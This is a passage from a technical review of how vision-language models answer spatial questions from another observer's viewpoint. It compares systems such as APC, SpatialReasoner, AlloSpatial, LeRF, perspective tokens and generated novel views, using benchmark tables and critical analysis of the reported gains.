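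| Task | Qwen2.5-VL (7B) alone | APC, numbers | APC, cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMFORT++, left or right | 43.3% | 88.7% | 89.7% |
| COMFORT++, which is closer | 74.3% | 96.0% | 94.3% |
| COMFORT++, visible or not | 51.3% | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| COMFORT++, which one it faces | 43.0% | 62.0% | 88.3% |
| Photographs, left or right | 35.0% | 71.9% | 72.8% |
| Photographs, visible or not | 45.1% | 62.8% | 67.4% |
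| Photographs, which one it faces | 53.5% | 61.0% | 66.5% |

The cubes and the numbers come from the same measurements, so the large gaps between them on visibility and facing must arise in the last step. Lee and colleagues attribute these gaps to simple logical errors in the model's handling of coordinates. To tell left from right, the model only has to check whether x is negative, but to judge visibility it has to infer from a negative z that the object is behind the observer and therefore out of sight. The cube version removes the need for this inference, because the drawing program leaves out everything behind the observer.

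The facing comparison is harder to interpret because the cube version's prompt explains that the viewer faces the object nearest the centre of the picture, while the numbers version's prompt has no such hint. On photographs, the cube version's advantage shrinks to about 5 points on both tasks, presumably because measurement errors affect both versions equally.

### How a wrong measurement becomes a wrong answer

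Each step depends on the ones before it, so if the detector picks the wrong sofa, even correct arithmetic gives the lamp's position relative to the wrong sitter. Some questions tolerate larger heading errors than others. In the example, the answer stays "left" unless the estimated heading is off by more than 63 degrees toward the lamp, or 117 degrees the other way. If objects are spread evenly around the observer, a heading error of 30 degrees reverses one in six left-right answers and changes one in three answers when the choices are front, back, left and right. Mistaking the back of the sofa for its front reverses every left-right answer.

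In *Keep it SymPL*, Jang, Shin and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the errors in their own similar system, SymPL. It uses the same detection, depth and orientation programs as APC, but draws an overhead map with the observer in the middle, facing up the page, and the other objects as coloured dots. It then splits the map into two coloured regions, so the question becomes which region a dot is in. For a left-right question, the regions are the left and right halves of the map.

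Jang and colleagues checked 100 questions from each of three 3DSRBench categories by hand. The most common error was a wrong heading for the observer, and they found no case in which the model misread the finished map. In this system, at least, the language model's task had become easy enough that nearly all the remaining errors came from the measurements and identifying the objects.

### A retest that lowered most scores

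In September 2026, Xiao and colleagues added APC to two newer models. The results were very different from the original ones.

| Task | Qwen3.5-4B | with APC | Qwen3.5-9B | with APC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniSpatial, camera | 74.7% | 41.2% | 80.2% | 42.2% |
| OmniSpatial, entity | 42.6% | 27.4% | 47.1% | 27.7% |
| OmniSpatial, imagined | 44.3% | 34.9% | 44.6% | 30.1% |
| 3DSRBench, orientation | 42.3% | 42.7% | 48.2% | 45.0% |
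| 3DSRBench, multi-object | 43.3% | 31.2% | 48.7% | 33.2% |
| ViewSpatial, person's gaze | 51.0% | 60.8% | 56.2% | 59.3% |
| ViewSpatial, from a person | 57.4% | 37.4% | 65.5% | 37.5% |

On OmniSpatial's entity-centred questions, both models with APC scored close to the chance level of 25% and below the 34% that GPT-4 Turbo got from the text alone. APC also increased Qwen3.5-9B's time per question from 77 to 368 seconds, probably because the model reasoned at length each time APC called it.

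APC can keep the camera's viewpoint, because the model can name the camera as the observer, though it may fail to do so. Xiao and colleagues are therefore not quite right to criticise APC for assuming that every question needs a change of viewpoint. When Jang and colleagues tested APC on questions asked from the camera's viewpoint, Qwen2.5-VL scored 86% on left and right by itself and about 50% with either version of APC. They say APC mistook the camera's viewpoint for that of an object in the scene. That can't easily explain why the numbers version scored only 27% on above and below, because facing another way doesn't change which of two things is higher. Even when the model names the camera, it still has to answer from the sketch instead of the photograph.

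A system can compute the observer's view without this loss. *Allocentric Perceiver*, a similar system, first sorts questions by viewpoint and keeps the camera's frame for camera questions. It gives the model measurements as text and removes the picture before the final answer. Across four older models, it raised average scores by 8 to 11 points on tasks from other viewpoints and by 2 to 8 points on camera tasks.

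APC also wasn't designed for many OmniSpatial questions. The sketch reduces each object to a position and a heading, so it omits size and shape. Counting chairs requires the detector to find each one separately. An imagined observer may not correspond to any object the detector can find. In the cube version, anything behind the observer disappears, although Lee and colleagues avoided this for left-right questions about photographs by moving the virtual camera back.

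Questions about where something is from a person's position are much closer to what APC was built for, yet Qwen3.5-9B lost 28 points on them when using APC. Tool errors probably account for part of this. *Allocentric Perceiver*, which uses a separate program to estimate the direction of people's heads, scored 49% on the same task with the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 57% with InternVL2.5-38B. Both scores are below the 65.5% that Qwen3.5-9B gets on its own, but they are well above APC's, which suggests that the details of the system matter a good deal.

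A sketch that leads to the right answer 57% of the time helps a model that would otherwise score 40% and hurts one that would score 65%. A stronger base model therefore explains why there was less to gain, but not why scores fell so close to chance. The 9B model did better than the 4B model on all seven tasks without APC, but with APC the two were within about 2 points of each other on six of them, so the information in the sketch evidently limited both models.

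The only clear gain is on the task of judging where a person is looking, and it may not be a real improvement. APC turns the scene so that the observer always faces straight ahead. If the person is the observer, the sketch makes "front" the natural answer whatever the person is doing. As noted earlier, a model that tends to answer "front" probably does well on this task even without the sketch.

Finally, both groups that retested APC were promoting rival systems, so they had less reason to make it perform well. Still, simple mishandling doesn't seem to explain their results. Jang and colleagues found that APC with numbers scored 78% on left-right questions about 3DSRBench photographs, better than Lee and colleagues had reported. But on a new set of rendered scenes much like COMFORT++, they found that APC with cubes scored 44% on left-right questions and 54% on which object is closer, compared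 with the 90% and 94% originally reported on COMFORT++.

Faulty measurements probably didn't cause that second drop, because SymPL scored 97% on the distance questions with mostly the same tools and the same language model. Either APC's later steps are fragile or something went wrong in running it. The retests are strong evidence that APC doesn't work as a general add-on, but weaker evidence against computing the observer's view.

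### SpatialReasoner: the model writes the coordinates

A model could estimate positions and directions itself instead of relying on a chain of separate programs. Ma, Chou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to do this in *SpatialReasoner*. They used vision programs to annotate web photographs with 3D positions and headings, then turned the annotations into questions with worked answers. They trained the model with supervised fine-tuning on 24,000 of these examples mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones, then with reinforcement learning on 1,200 questions that people had checked. The reward depended only on the final answer and its format.

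The model's overall score on 3DSRBench rose from 48.4% to 60.3%, and its orientation score from 40.6% to 55.2%. Fine-tuning alone raised the overall score to 58.3%, but only to 51.9% when the training answers left out the coordinates and the steps. Writing out the calculation therefore seems to account for most of the improvement, though this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the coordinates from that of the step-by-step format.

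In one example, the model is asked which side of a bus faces a green board. It writes that the bus is at (−3.7, 2.1, 14.7) and the board at (2.2, 3.1, 19.8), and subtracts to get the direction from the bus to the board, (5.9, 1.0, 5.1). It then estimates that the bus's front points in the direction (0.1, 0.0, −1.0) and its left side in the direction (−0.9, 0.0, −0.4), compares each with the direction of the board, and correctly answers "right".

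However, the arithmetic is wrong. The model calculates that the board is 98 degrees from the bus's front, but its own numbers give about 125 degrees. The bus's front and left directions are also only about 72 degrees apart instead of 90. The answer is still correct because the board is much closer to the bus's right than to any other side.

Ma and colleagues conclude that most errors come from perception. In a check with 300 questions, the final model estimated an object's heading to within 30 degrees 31% of the time. When it was given the 3D information and only had to compute an angle, it came within 30 degrees 52.5% of the time. A few lines of code would compute all of these angles correctly, so arithmetic is also a substantial weakness. APC leaves that step to a program. Reinforcement learning slightly lowered both figures from their levels after fine-tuning, 35.5% and 55%, probably because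 the reward ignored the intermediate steps.

Writing coordinates can also keep a model from using helpful shortcuts. SpatialReasoner's score fell from 83% to 73% on distance questions from another test, CV-Bench, but rose from 49% to 71% on the corresponding 3DSRBench questions. Choosing the object that is closer in the flat picture scores 80% on the CV-Bench questions but only 34% on the 3DSRBench ones. The model always calculates in 3D, even when a shortcut would work, which Ma and colleagues list as a limitation.

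The gains depend on the kind of question. When the researchers left questions about several objects out of training, fine-tuning alone gave 40.0% on them, no better than the original model's 40.5%. Adding reinforcement learning gave 43.4%, and reinforcement learning without fine-tuning gave 46.6%. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, SpatialReasoner scored 35% on OmniSpatial's entity-centred questions, barely more than GPT-4 Turbo scored without the pictures. Their 3DSRBench scores for SpatialReasoner were within about 3 points of the original ones, so a poor setup probably doesn't explain the low OmniSpatial score. SpatialReasoner does run quickly, taking about 2 seconds per question.

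### AlloSpatial: checking the map against the pictures

If measurements are often wrong, a model should be able to override them. *AlloSpatial* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) builds this ability into a system for videos and sets of photographs. Its mapping tool, World2Mind, estimates depth and camera positions, labels the objects specified by the model, and discards points that look unreliable. It condenses the rest into a short text list that gives each object's position, size and height, and shows which objects are inside or on others. It also records how many points support each object, as a rough measure of confidence.

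The model first describes the pictures and decides whether it needs a map. It then notes the evidence from the pictures and the map separately. Finally, it looks for conflicts between the two and either decides which to trust or requests another map. According to its instructions, the map may omit objects, include "ghost instances" or have drifting coordinates.

In one published example of why the warning is needed, four photographs show a chair from the front, left, back and right, so the camera's headings for the front and back views should be 180 degrees apart. The map shows them 56 degrees apart and has the camera for another view inside the chair.

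The table shows scores without and with AlloSpatial. Ruan and colleagues gave the closed models only instructions and the tool, with up to 32 frames per video. They trained the two Qwen models to use the procedure and gave them 7 frames per video.

| Model | VSI-Bench, all tasks | VSI-Bench, relative direction | MindCube |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.7 → 54.0% | 40.7 → 41.1% | 49.9 → 54.6% |
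| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.4 → 56.0% | 47.2 → 62.7% | 48.5 → 62.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.2 → 61.0% | 44.8 → 67.7% | 75.1 → 81.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained | 45.1 → 53.5% | 37.8 → 59.3% | 28.3 → 69.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained | 48.5 → 54.2% | 44.1 → 64.1% | – |

Every overall score rose, but GPT-5.2 hardly improved on relative direction, the VSI-Bench task that most clearly requires another viewpoint. Maps also lowered scores where their measurements were poor. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's score on object size fell from 71% to 58%.

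Much of the 4B model's large gain on MindCube came from training on the same questions and answers without the map, which raised its score from 28% to about 53%. The map and the checking procedure together account for roughly the last 16 points. On VSI-Bench, the same training without the map raised the score only from 45.1% to 46.2% at best, which suggests that the map mattered more there. Neither comparison tests the checking procedure separately from the map, so they don't show how much the checking contributes.

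AlloSpatial's scores also can't be compared with APC's, because their tests measure different abilities. VSI-Bench's relative-direction questions don't depend on which way any object faces. World2Mind describes an object's outline on the floor as an ellipse or a rectangle, and neither shows which side is the front. For the question about sitting on the sofa, the map could place the sofa and the lamp correctly, but the model would still have to judge from the photograph which way the sofa faces.

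## Teaching a model the observer's front, left and up

Training can make a model better at judging an observer's heading from a photograph. Some groups have trained models on large numbers of viewpoint questions without specifying a method for answering them. Others have trained models to represent the observer's heading explicitly.

### Training on viewpoint questions

For *SAT*, Ray, Duan and colleagues (2024) generated 175,000 questions from simulated apartments, where a program has access to every object's position. About 6,000 of the questions require a change of viewpoint. For these, the program marks a spot in the picture with an X, moves a virtual camera there, and checks what lies to the left and right. The model must identify which side an object would be on for someone at the X facing 90 degrees to the left or right.

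After training, LLaVA-1.5-13B's score on new questions of this kind from the same simulator rose from 39.9% to 98.5%, where guessing would score 50%. The evidence from real photographs is much weaker. The photograph test has only 150 questions, about 30 for each of five kinds, and Ray and colleagues report only the average, which rose from 41.6% to 54.9%. That is too close to 50% to rule out guessing. A second model, LLaVA-Video-7B, beat chance on the photographs after training, scoring 63.4%, but its score on VSI-Bench's relative-direction questions barely changed (42.0% before, 41.1% after).

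The model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on ViewSpatial-style questions also did far better on its own benchmark than elsewhere. Its best score there, 90%, was on questions about where a person is looking. This is not very convincing, because the same orientation program supplied most of the answers in both training and testing, so the model could score well by copying the program's mistakes. Its rise from 29% to 71% on questions about where things are from a person's position is better evidence, because people annotated the test questions, while the training examples of this kind came from another dataset, Spatial-MM, and made up only about 1,000 of the 43,000.

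To test the model on unfamiliar material, the researchers wrote questions in everyday language about 50 new pictures. The model's score rose from 6 to 11 out of 25 on indoor scenes, but only from 5 to 6 out of 25 on outdoor ones. On VSI-Bench's route-planning questions, it rose from 22% to 31%.

More data of the same general sort does not close the gap. In *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained several open models on about 8.5 million examples, including SAT, and wrote many new perspective-taking questions because earlier datasets had so few. InternVL3-8B improved from 38.7% to 54.7% on ViewSpatial-Bench and from 44.3% to 55.5% on 3DSRBench, where guessing would score 45.8% under their scoring. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 9 points on ViewSpatial-Bench and none on 3DSRBench. Li and colleagues' small model, trained on questions like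 the test's, reached 82% on ViewSpatial-Bench with about 1/200 as much data. Cai and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning and three styles of written reasoning, but none reliably beat plain questions and answers.

### Perspective tokens

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Leonard and Murray added about 700 new tokens to LLaVA-1.5-13B's vocabulary so that the model could write down an observer's orientation before answering. They made two versions.

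The first, which they call embodiment tokens, describes a person's body. The model writes the picture coordinates of the shoulders and hips, then one of eight tokens for the direction of the torso. If the right shoulder is at (x_R, y_R) and the left at (x_L, y_L), with y increasing down the picture, the direction is

θ = atan2(−(y_R − y_L), x_R − x_L).

A person facing away from the camera has the right shoulder on the right of the picture, so θ is near 0 degrees, while for a person facing the camera it is near 180. But the formula measures the tilt of the shoulder line in the picture, not how far the person has turned. When an upright person turns in front of a camera at shoulder height, the shoulders stay level in the picture, so θ stays near 0 and then jumps to 180. These tokens therefore usually encode little more than whether the person faces toward the camera or away. That is enough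 to decide whether to swap left and right, but it doesn't help much with a person standing side-on.

The second version, called rotation tokens, gives the position and heading of both the observer and the object in question. Ten tokens represent headings spaced 36 degrees apart. The headings used for training came from Orient-Anything. Because these tokens don't refer to shoulders, they can also describe a chair or a dog.

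The training left the vision encoder unchanged. At first the model only had to write the tokens for each picture, and questions were gradually mixed in. The training used 18,000 to 20,000 examples of writing tokens, but only 400 questions with answers for embodiment tokens and 1,300 for rotation tokens. At test time, the model wrote the tokens without help from another program. As a control, Leonard and Murray trained other models to write the same information in ordinary words.

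The scores below average two runs, one with written reasoning and one without. The numbers of questions are those that fit the published percentages.

| Test | Original | Embodiment tokens | Same, in words | Rotation tokens | Same, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered figures (20) | 50% | 95% | 83% | 90% | 88% |
| LEGO photographs (33) | 52% | 85% | 75% | 87% | 87% |
| Everyday photographs (45–48) | 29–31% | 79% | 84% | 86% | 84% |
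| 3DSRBench (45) | 40% | 54% | 63% | 62% | 62% |

Both versions largely removed the egocentric errors. On the rendered figures that faced roughly toward the camera, the score rose from zero to 95% with embodiment tokens and to 80% with rotation tokens.

Leonard and Murray conclude that special tokens are necessary to fully overcome the bias, but their control gives little support for this. Embodiment tokens beat words on the first two tests and lost to them on the other two. Rotation tokens and words were nearly tied. Over both runs, the tokens led by 36 correct answers to 35 on the rendered figures, and by 77 to 76 on the everyday photographs. Whether the model states the heading seems to matter more than whether it uses tokens or words to do so.

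Some observers in the 3DSRBench questions are animals or chair-like furniture, and Leonard and Murray say rotation tokens generalize to them. The published examples show correct answers for both kinds. But the test also includes people, with no separate score for non-human observers, and the model that described shoulders and hips in words did as well as the one with rotation tokens. Rotation tokens are the more sensible choice for a chair, though the 45 mixed questions can't show how much they help.

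### Signs of orientation in the original model

Leonard and Murray also examined whether the model's internal numbers, or units, responded to the figure's orientation before and after training. They recorded units where information from the picture enters the language model and in the last layer. They then counted the units whose response differed depending on whether the figure faced roughly the same way as the camera or the opposite way. The original model already had many such units, and training usually increased their number. Their average response changed smoothly with the figure's angle instead of switching between two values.

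This suggests that the original model had some information about heading but did not use it. The evidence is not strong, because a unit counted as sensitive if a test gave p < 0.05, and about 50 in every 1,000 would pass by chance. A sensitive unit might also be responding to something that changes with heading, such as how much of the face is visible. Gopinath and colleagues found that information about even simple rotation within the picture is spread over tens of thousands of numbers in the encoder's output, which may make it hard for a language model to use without training.

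### Supplying the angle directly

*OrientSAM* (Fan, Yin and Li, 2026) gives the model each object's heading as numbers. An orientation program estimates the object's angle φ, and the system converts it into (sin φ, cos φ, sin 2φ, cos 2φ). This gives nearly equal values for 1 degree and 359 degrees, which are almost the same direction but very different numbers. On Spatial-MM's questions from viewpoints other than the camera's, the system scored 87% with these four numbers and 75% with the plain angle.

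Fine-tuning on the same data without the orientation information gave 43%. In another control, Fan and colleagues replaced each orientation token with one from another object of the same category, and the model scored 66%. Correct headings therefore account for about half of the 44-point gain, perhaps more, since a substituted heading will sometimes be right. The rest must come from the full system's other additions, such as depth information and a training order that starts with headings. These shares are rough because the test has only about 130 questions.

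Another model, SpatialRGPT, scored 41% when its prompt described the angle in words and 40% when it didn't. The hint about the LEGO figure's heading also barely helped. Leonard and Murray's models, by contrast, had learned from examples how to use such descriptions.

The gains were smaller on OmniSpatial. OrientSAM scored 44.6% on entity-centred questions, compared with 33.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On questions with imagined viewpoints, OrientSAM scored 43.9% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 37.4%.

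### LeRF: drawing the axes on the picture

In September 2026, Xiao and colleagues trained a model to mark the observer's directions on the photograph and then look at the result. They had first tried drawing axes estimated by OrientAnything-V2 on the pictures, which substantially improved an untrained model's answers. LeRF learns to supply the axes itself. For the question about the lamp and the sofa that faces the camera, it would work as follows:

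1. The model decides whether the question requires another viewpoint. If not, it writes a fixed phrase and answers from the original photograph.
2. If so, it names the observer, here the sofa, and gives the picture coordinates of an origin and the tips of three arrows for front, left and up.
3. A simple drawing program adds the arrows to the photograph in red, green and blue.
4. The model receives the new picture, with the coordinates removed from the conversation, and reasons its way to an answer.

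The arrows are flat projections of directions in space. Suppose the observer is at (X, Y, Z) relative to the camera, where Z is depth, and a direction has the components (a, b, c). The arrow for that direction is proportional to (a − cX/Z, b − cY/Z) in the picture. For a sofa in the middle of the picture, X and Y are 0, so only a and b remain. If that sofa faces the camera, its front direction is (0, 0, −1), so its front arrow has no length.

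In such cases the program draws a circled dot for "toward the camera" or a circled cross for "away from it". It chooses between them using the other two arrows. If the left arrow points to the right of the picture and the up arrow points up, the front arrow must point toward the camera. The lamp is on the side the green arrow points to, so it is on the sitter's left.

The drawing shows directions but not distances. If the sofa faces the right of the picture, its left points away from the camera. To answer "right", the model still has to determine that the lamp is nearer to the camera than the sofa is.

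Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B in two stages, with the vision encoder frozen in both. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on photographs and rendered pictures of objects and people with known headings. The model learned to name the observer and place the four points. About 20% of the examples were questions that need no change of viewpoint, and for these the model learned to write the fixed phrase. No example in this stage taught it to answer a question.

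The second stage was reinforcement learning on about 8,000 perspective-taking questions. The model tried each question eight times and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers excluded the part of the output that placed the arrows from the update, so the reward did not directly affect how the model placed them.

| Test | LeRF-4B | Change | LeRF-9B | Change |
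|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniSpatial, camera | 72.4% | −2.4 | 74.3% | −5.9 |
| OmniSpatial, entity | 49.4% | +6.8 | 54.0% | +6.9 |
| OmniSpatial, imagined | 46.8% | +2.4 | 55.7% | +11.1 |
| 3DSRBench, orientation | 45.9% | +3.6 | 53.8% | +5.6 |
| 3DSRBench, multi-object | 44.6% | +1.3 | 50.3% | +1.6 |
| ViewSpatial, person's gaze | 56.3% | +5.3 | 61.9% | +5.7 |
| ViewSpatial, from a person | 67.9% | +10.4 | 74.2% | +8.7 |

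On OmniSpatial, LeRF-9B scored 6.91 percentage points higher than the same model without LeRF on entity-centred questions (about 26 more correct answers) and 11.08 points higher on imagined viewpoints (about 9 more), but 5.89 points lower on camera questions (about 6 fewer). The smaller model did not show the large gain on imagined viewpoints, with only about 2 more correct answers.

LeRF-9B is also faster than the original model, taking 52 seconds per question instead of 77, because it writes less before answering. It still makes errors when it draws the arrows in the wrong directions, attaches them to the wrong observer, or misinterprets a reasonable drawing.

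### How much of the gain comes from the drawing

Xiao and colleagues write that their analyses show the "causal role" of the drawing. In one test, they rotated the drawn axes by 90 degrees before showing them to the model, and its OmniSpatial score fell from 57.97% to 54.05%, still above the original model's 52.76%. The score should have fallen much further if the model depended on the arrows for its directions.

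LeRF-9B draws axes for more than 84% of the questions that need another viewpoint, or at least 385 questions. Wrong axes reduce its correct answers by a net 22. The arrows clearly have some influence, but the model often answers correctly even when they are wrong, despite being instructed to trust the drawing over its own judgement. Some questions, such as those about distance, don't depend on the arrows. A quarter-turn within the picture would also leave "up" pointing sideways, which might help the model detect the mistake. Turning the axes around the observer's vertical, so that front became back and left became right, would make the mistake harder to detect.

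The researchers also varied the training and the drawing separately. With the drawing turned off, the model still named the observer and placed the points, but it got back the original photograph instead of a drawing.

| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | Drawing in reinforcement learning | Drawing in the test | Camera | Entity | Imagined | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 80.2% | 47.1% | 44.6% | 52.8% |
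| Fine-tuning only | – | yes | 69.8% | 34.5% | 34.2% | 40.9% |
| Reinforcement learning only | no | no | 80.3% | 49.4% | 45.2% | 54.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only | yes | yes | 74.3% | 50.2% | 44.8% | 53.8% |
| Both | no | no | 72.9% | 54.6% | 49.4% | 57.2% |
| Both | no | yes | 69.8% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Both | yes | no | 76.5% | 50.4% | 50.6% | 55.2% |
| Both | yes | yes | 74.3% | 54.0% | 55.7% | 58.0% |

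Most of the improvement comes from the training. With both stages and no drawing at any point, the model scored 57.18%, a gain of 4.4 points out of LeRF's total of 5.2. The drawing added the other 0.8 points, or about four questions out of 561. On entity-centred questions, the version without drawings scored slightly higher than the full system.

Neither stage achieves this alone. Supervised fine-tuning alone lowered the score to 40.86%, presumably because the model had practised only the first step and had become worse at answering. The fine-tuned model could place the axes and see the drawing, so good axes are evidently not enough. Reinforcement learning alone added 1.6 points. It was much more effective after the model had learned to place the axes, perhaps because the model could then recognise headings well enough to find correct answers and learn from them.

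This would also explain why drawn axes helped the untrained model so much more. They gave it information it could not get from the picture, whereas a trained model can usually infer from the picture which way a visible person faces. But the experiments don't show that learning front, left and up as arrows is better than learning headings in some other form. Testing that would require a version of the first stage in which the model answers questions about the same headings in words.

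### Why the drawing helps with imagined viewpoints

Imagined viewpoints are the exception. After both training stages, the model scored 49% to 51% on them without the drawing and 55% to 56% with it, whether or not it had seen drawings during reinforcement learning. Rotating the axes also lowered the score most on imagined viewpoints, by 8 points.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that the drawing gives the model an anchor. Arrows add little when the observer is a visible person, because the person's body already shows a heading. When the observer is only described, as someone "standing in front of the refrigerator", the model has to work out a position and heading that the photograph doesn't show. The arrows keep both in the image while the model reasons about everything else.

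The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference is about five questions out of 83, and all the comparisons use the same 83. When the model was not fine-tuned first, the drawing made no difference to imagined viewpoints, probably because the model placed the axes badly. A written note of the observer's heading might also serve as an anchor. In LeRF the model loses its coordinates after the first step, so the version without a drawing has no record of the heading. Leonard and Murray's results with ordinary words give some reason to think that a sentence would work as well as a drawing.

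### The cost on camera questions

LeRF-9B made a drawing for about 3 of OmniSpatial's 102 camera questions (2.94%). It lost about 6 correct answers on the camera questions, so unwanted drawings can't account for the whole loss. Most of the loss probably comes from how training changed the model. Fine-tuning alone lowered the camera score from 80% to 70%, and reinforcement learning recovered less than half of the drop.

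Perspective tokens also lowered accuracy on questions about another observer when the answer was the same from the camera's view. On the everyday photographs, the original LLaVA got about 10 of 12 such questions right, and the model with embodiment tokens got about 7. Chen and colleagues' trained robot likewise did worse than the untrained one with the wheelchair that faced away from the camera. A model that has learned to correct for the camera's viewpoint may do so even when no correction is needed.

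The loss can be avoided. OrientSAM scored 67.1% on OmniSpatial's camera questions, compared with 64.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. OrientSAM's training included 400,000 ordinary spatial and visual questions alongside the 150,000 about headings and other viewpoints, whereas LeRF's first stage contained no answers to ordinary questions. LeRF could also avoid most of the loss without retraining, because it already classifies about 97% of camera questions as needing no drawing. A system that kept both models could pass those questions to the original Qwen3.5-9B.

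## Generating a picture from the observer's position

LeRF draws arrows on the camera's photograph, so the model must still infer what they mean from another person's position. Novel-view synthesis instead generates a picture from a position where no camera stood. If a generator could show what a person on the sofa sees, "Is the lamp on my left or my right?" would become an ordinary question about a picture, the kind models answer best.

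The generator may invent details. A sofa that faces the camera is a particularly hard case, because the sitter sees the backs of objects that the photograph shows from the front, and also the wall behind the camera, which isn't in the photograph. Invented wallpaper does no harm, but a lamp on the wrong side leads to a wrong answer. The lamp may also be missing from the generated picture, because on the earlier floor plan it is too far to the sitter's left to fit in an ordinary picture.

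### Pictures made while the model answers

As an alternative to their coloured cubes, Lee and colleagues generated pictures of the scene from the observer's position and showed them to Qwen2.5-VL. They used ViewCrafter, a program that estimates a cloud of 3D points from a photograph, which helps it generate new pictures. On left-right questions about real photographs, the model scored 28.4% with the generated pictures and 35.0% with the original photographs. Guessing would score 25% under the strict scoring rule. The researchers blame the low score on noise and invented content in the generated pictures.

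A second method turned each object into a 3D model and rendered the result from the observer's position. It scored 50.1%, compared with 72.8% for the cubes. Of the three methods, the one with the least realistic pictures worked best. For a left-right question, having recognisable objects in the right places evidently matters more than having a realistic scene.

*MindJourney* (2025) searches through many views generated by a world model, in this case a video generator that shows what a camera would see as it moved or turned. A selection step picks the views that seem helpful, and the vision-language model uses them to answer. All four models tested improved on SAT, whose questions include changes of viewpoint, and GPT-4.1 with the generated views beat OpenAI's o1 without them.

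The gains may not extend to harder tests. Jha (2025), in *Probing the effectiveness of World Models for Spatial Reasoning through Test-time Scaling*, replaced the selection step with one that checks specific claims about individual frames. This improved results on SAT's photographs. On MMSI-Bench, a harder test with several pictures per question, more searching did not give consistent gains with any selection method, and Jha suspects that the generated views lack the necessary detail. *Thinking with Novel Views* (2026) reports that generated views added 1.3 points on spatial questions and nothing on general ones. It attributes errors to requests for the wrong view, faulty pictures, and models that misread good pictures.

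A generator built for the purpose can do better. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialASM*, trained an image-editing model on 140,000 examples to show a scene from a point marked on one of the input pictures. They compared it with other generators on 200 questions from each of MindCube's two harder parts. These are the results for Kimi K2.5, which planned the viewpoints itself:

| Generator | Among | Around | Distortion of the scene |
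|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 69.0% | – |
| GPT-Image2 | 52.0% | 71.0% | 0.157 |
| SpatialEdit | 52.5% | 69.0% | 0.138 |
| SVC | 52.5% | 74.0% | 0.072 |
| SpatialASM's generator | 68.0% | 80.5% | 0.099 |

The last column measures how much a generated picture changes a 3D reconstruction of the scene. SVC, which MindJourney also used, distorted the scene least but helped much less than SpatialASM's generator. Liu and colleagues think this is because SpatialASM marks the new viewpoint on the original picture, which makes the two pictures easier to relate. If so, some of the gain may come from the marker rather than the generated picture. They don't report giving the model the marker alone, which would settle this.

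### Training with pictures and answering without them

A model might also learn to generate a picture of the observer's view. In *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Bigverdi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with BAGEL, a model that can both interpret and generate pictures. Some questions, like those in SAT, ask which side an object would be on for someone who stood at an X in a simulated room and turned 90 degrees. Others ask whether the object would be closer or farther away.

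The simulator can render the true view from the X. The researchers trained BAGEL to generate this view, which they call imaginative perception tokens, and then answer the question. They trained other versions on the answers alone, or on reasoning that GPT-5.1 wrote from the simulator's records. The training set had about 20,500 questions.

| Training | Same simulator (238 questions) | Another simulator (300) | SAT (66) |
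|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 62.7% | 34.9% |
| Answers only | 97.5% | 82.0% | 59.1% |
| Written reasoning | 83.1% | 70.3% | 50.0% |
| Pictures | 96.8% | 87.0% | 57.6% |
| Pictures, mixed with answer-only examples | 97.8% | 87.7% | 63.6% |

Training on pictures clearly beat training on written reasoning, but its advantage over training on answers alone is doubtful. The picture-trained model got about 15 more answers right than the answer-trained model in the second simulator and one fewer on SAT. It also had an extra chance to do well, because the main results use the better of its scores with and without generating a picture first.

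Generating the picture at answer time did not help. In the first simulator, the picture-trained model scored 96.8% whether or not it generated a picture, and 96.7% when it was given the true view, though scores this high leave little room for improvement. In the second simulator, it scored 83.3% when it generated a picture at the default resolution, so the 87.0% in the table apparently comes from answering directly. Any benefit from the pictures must therefore come from training.

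In a harder task from the same study, the model sees a map with a path on it and the views from both ends of the path, and must say which object a walker would see to one side at the midpoint. The picture-trained model scored 61.1% when it answered directly. Its score rose to 86.7% when it received the walker's true view, but fell to 50.4% when it first generated that view itself.

Liu and colleagues also used their generator to make training data. They took spatial questions that a model had answered wrongly, had the model plan new viewpoints, and generated the views from them. If the model then answered correctly and the views did not distort the scene too much, they replaced each view with a caption and kept the whole chain of reasoning as a training example. A model trained on these examples learns to describe a view it hasn't seen.

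The distortion filter can penalise accurate views. It compares reconstructions of the scene with and without the generated view, measuring how far each point in one lies from the nearest point in the other. A view that correctly shows an unseen corner of the room adds points far from all the existing ones, so it counts as distorted. The filter therefore favours views of things the cameras had already seen, which reduces invented content but also limits how much new information a view can add.

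After this fine-tuning, the model was trained with reinforcement learning to match views to positions. In one version of the task, it saw a generated view and had to choose which of four numbered points on the original picture the view was taken from. In the other, it read a description of a position and direction and had to choose the matching view from four.

The full training raised four models' average scores across seven spatial benchmarks by 1.2 to 3.5 points and their ViewSpatial-Bench scores by 0.6 to 3.0 points. Qwen3-VL-4B gained the most on ViewSpatial-Bench, and the matching task contributed almost nothing to that gain. The model scored 43.2% without training, 43.6% after the matching task alone, and 46.2% after the written reasoning, with or without the matching task.

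Liu and colleagues don't report results for a model trained on the same questions with only the answers. The nearest comparison is HoliSpatial-8B, which started from the same Qwen3-VL-8B model as SpatialASM-8B and was trained on the dataset that supplied SpatialASM's questions, but without the imagined views. HoliSpatial-8B scored 50.1% on ViewSpatial-Bench and 52.0% on MindCube, compared with 46.8% and 43.9% for SpatialASM-8B. SpatialASM-8B had the higher average over all seven benchmarks, and the amounts of training data differ, so the comparison is only a rough guide, but it gives no sign that the imagined views themselves help with questions about viewpoints.

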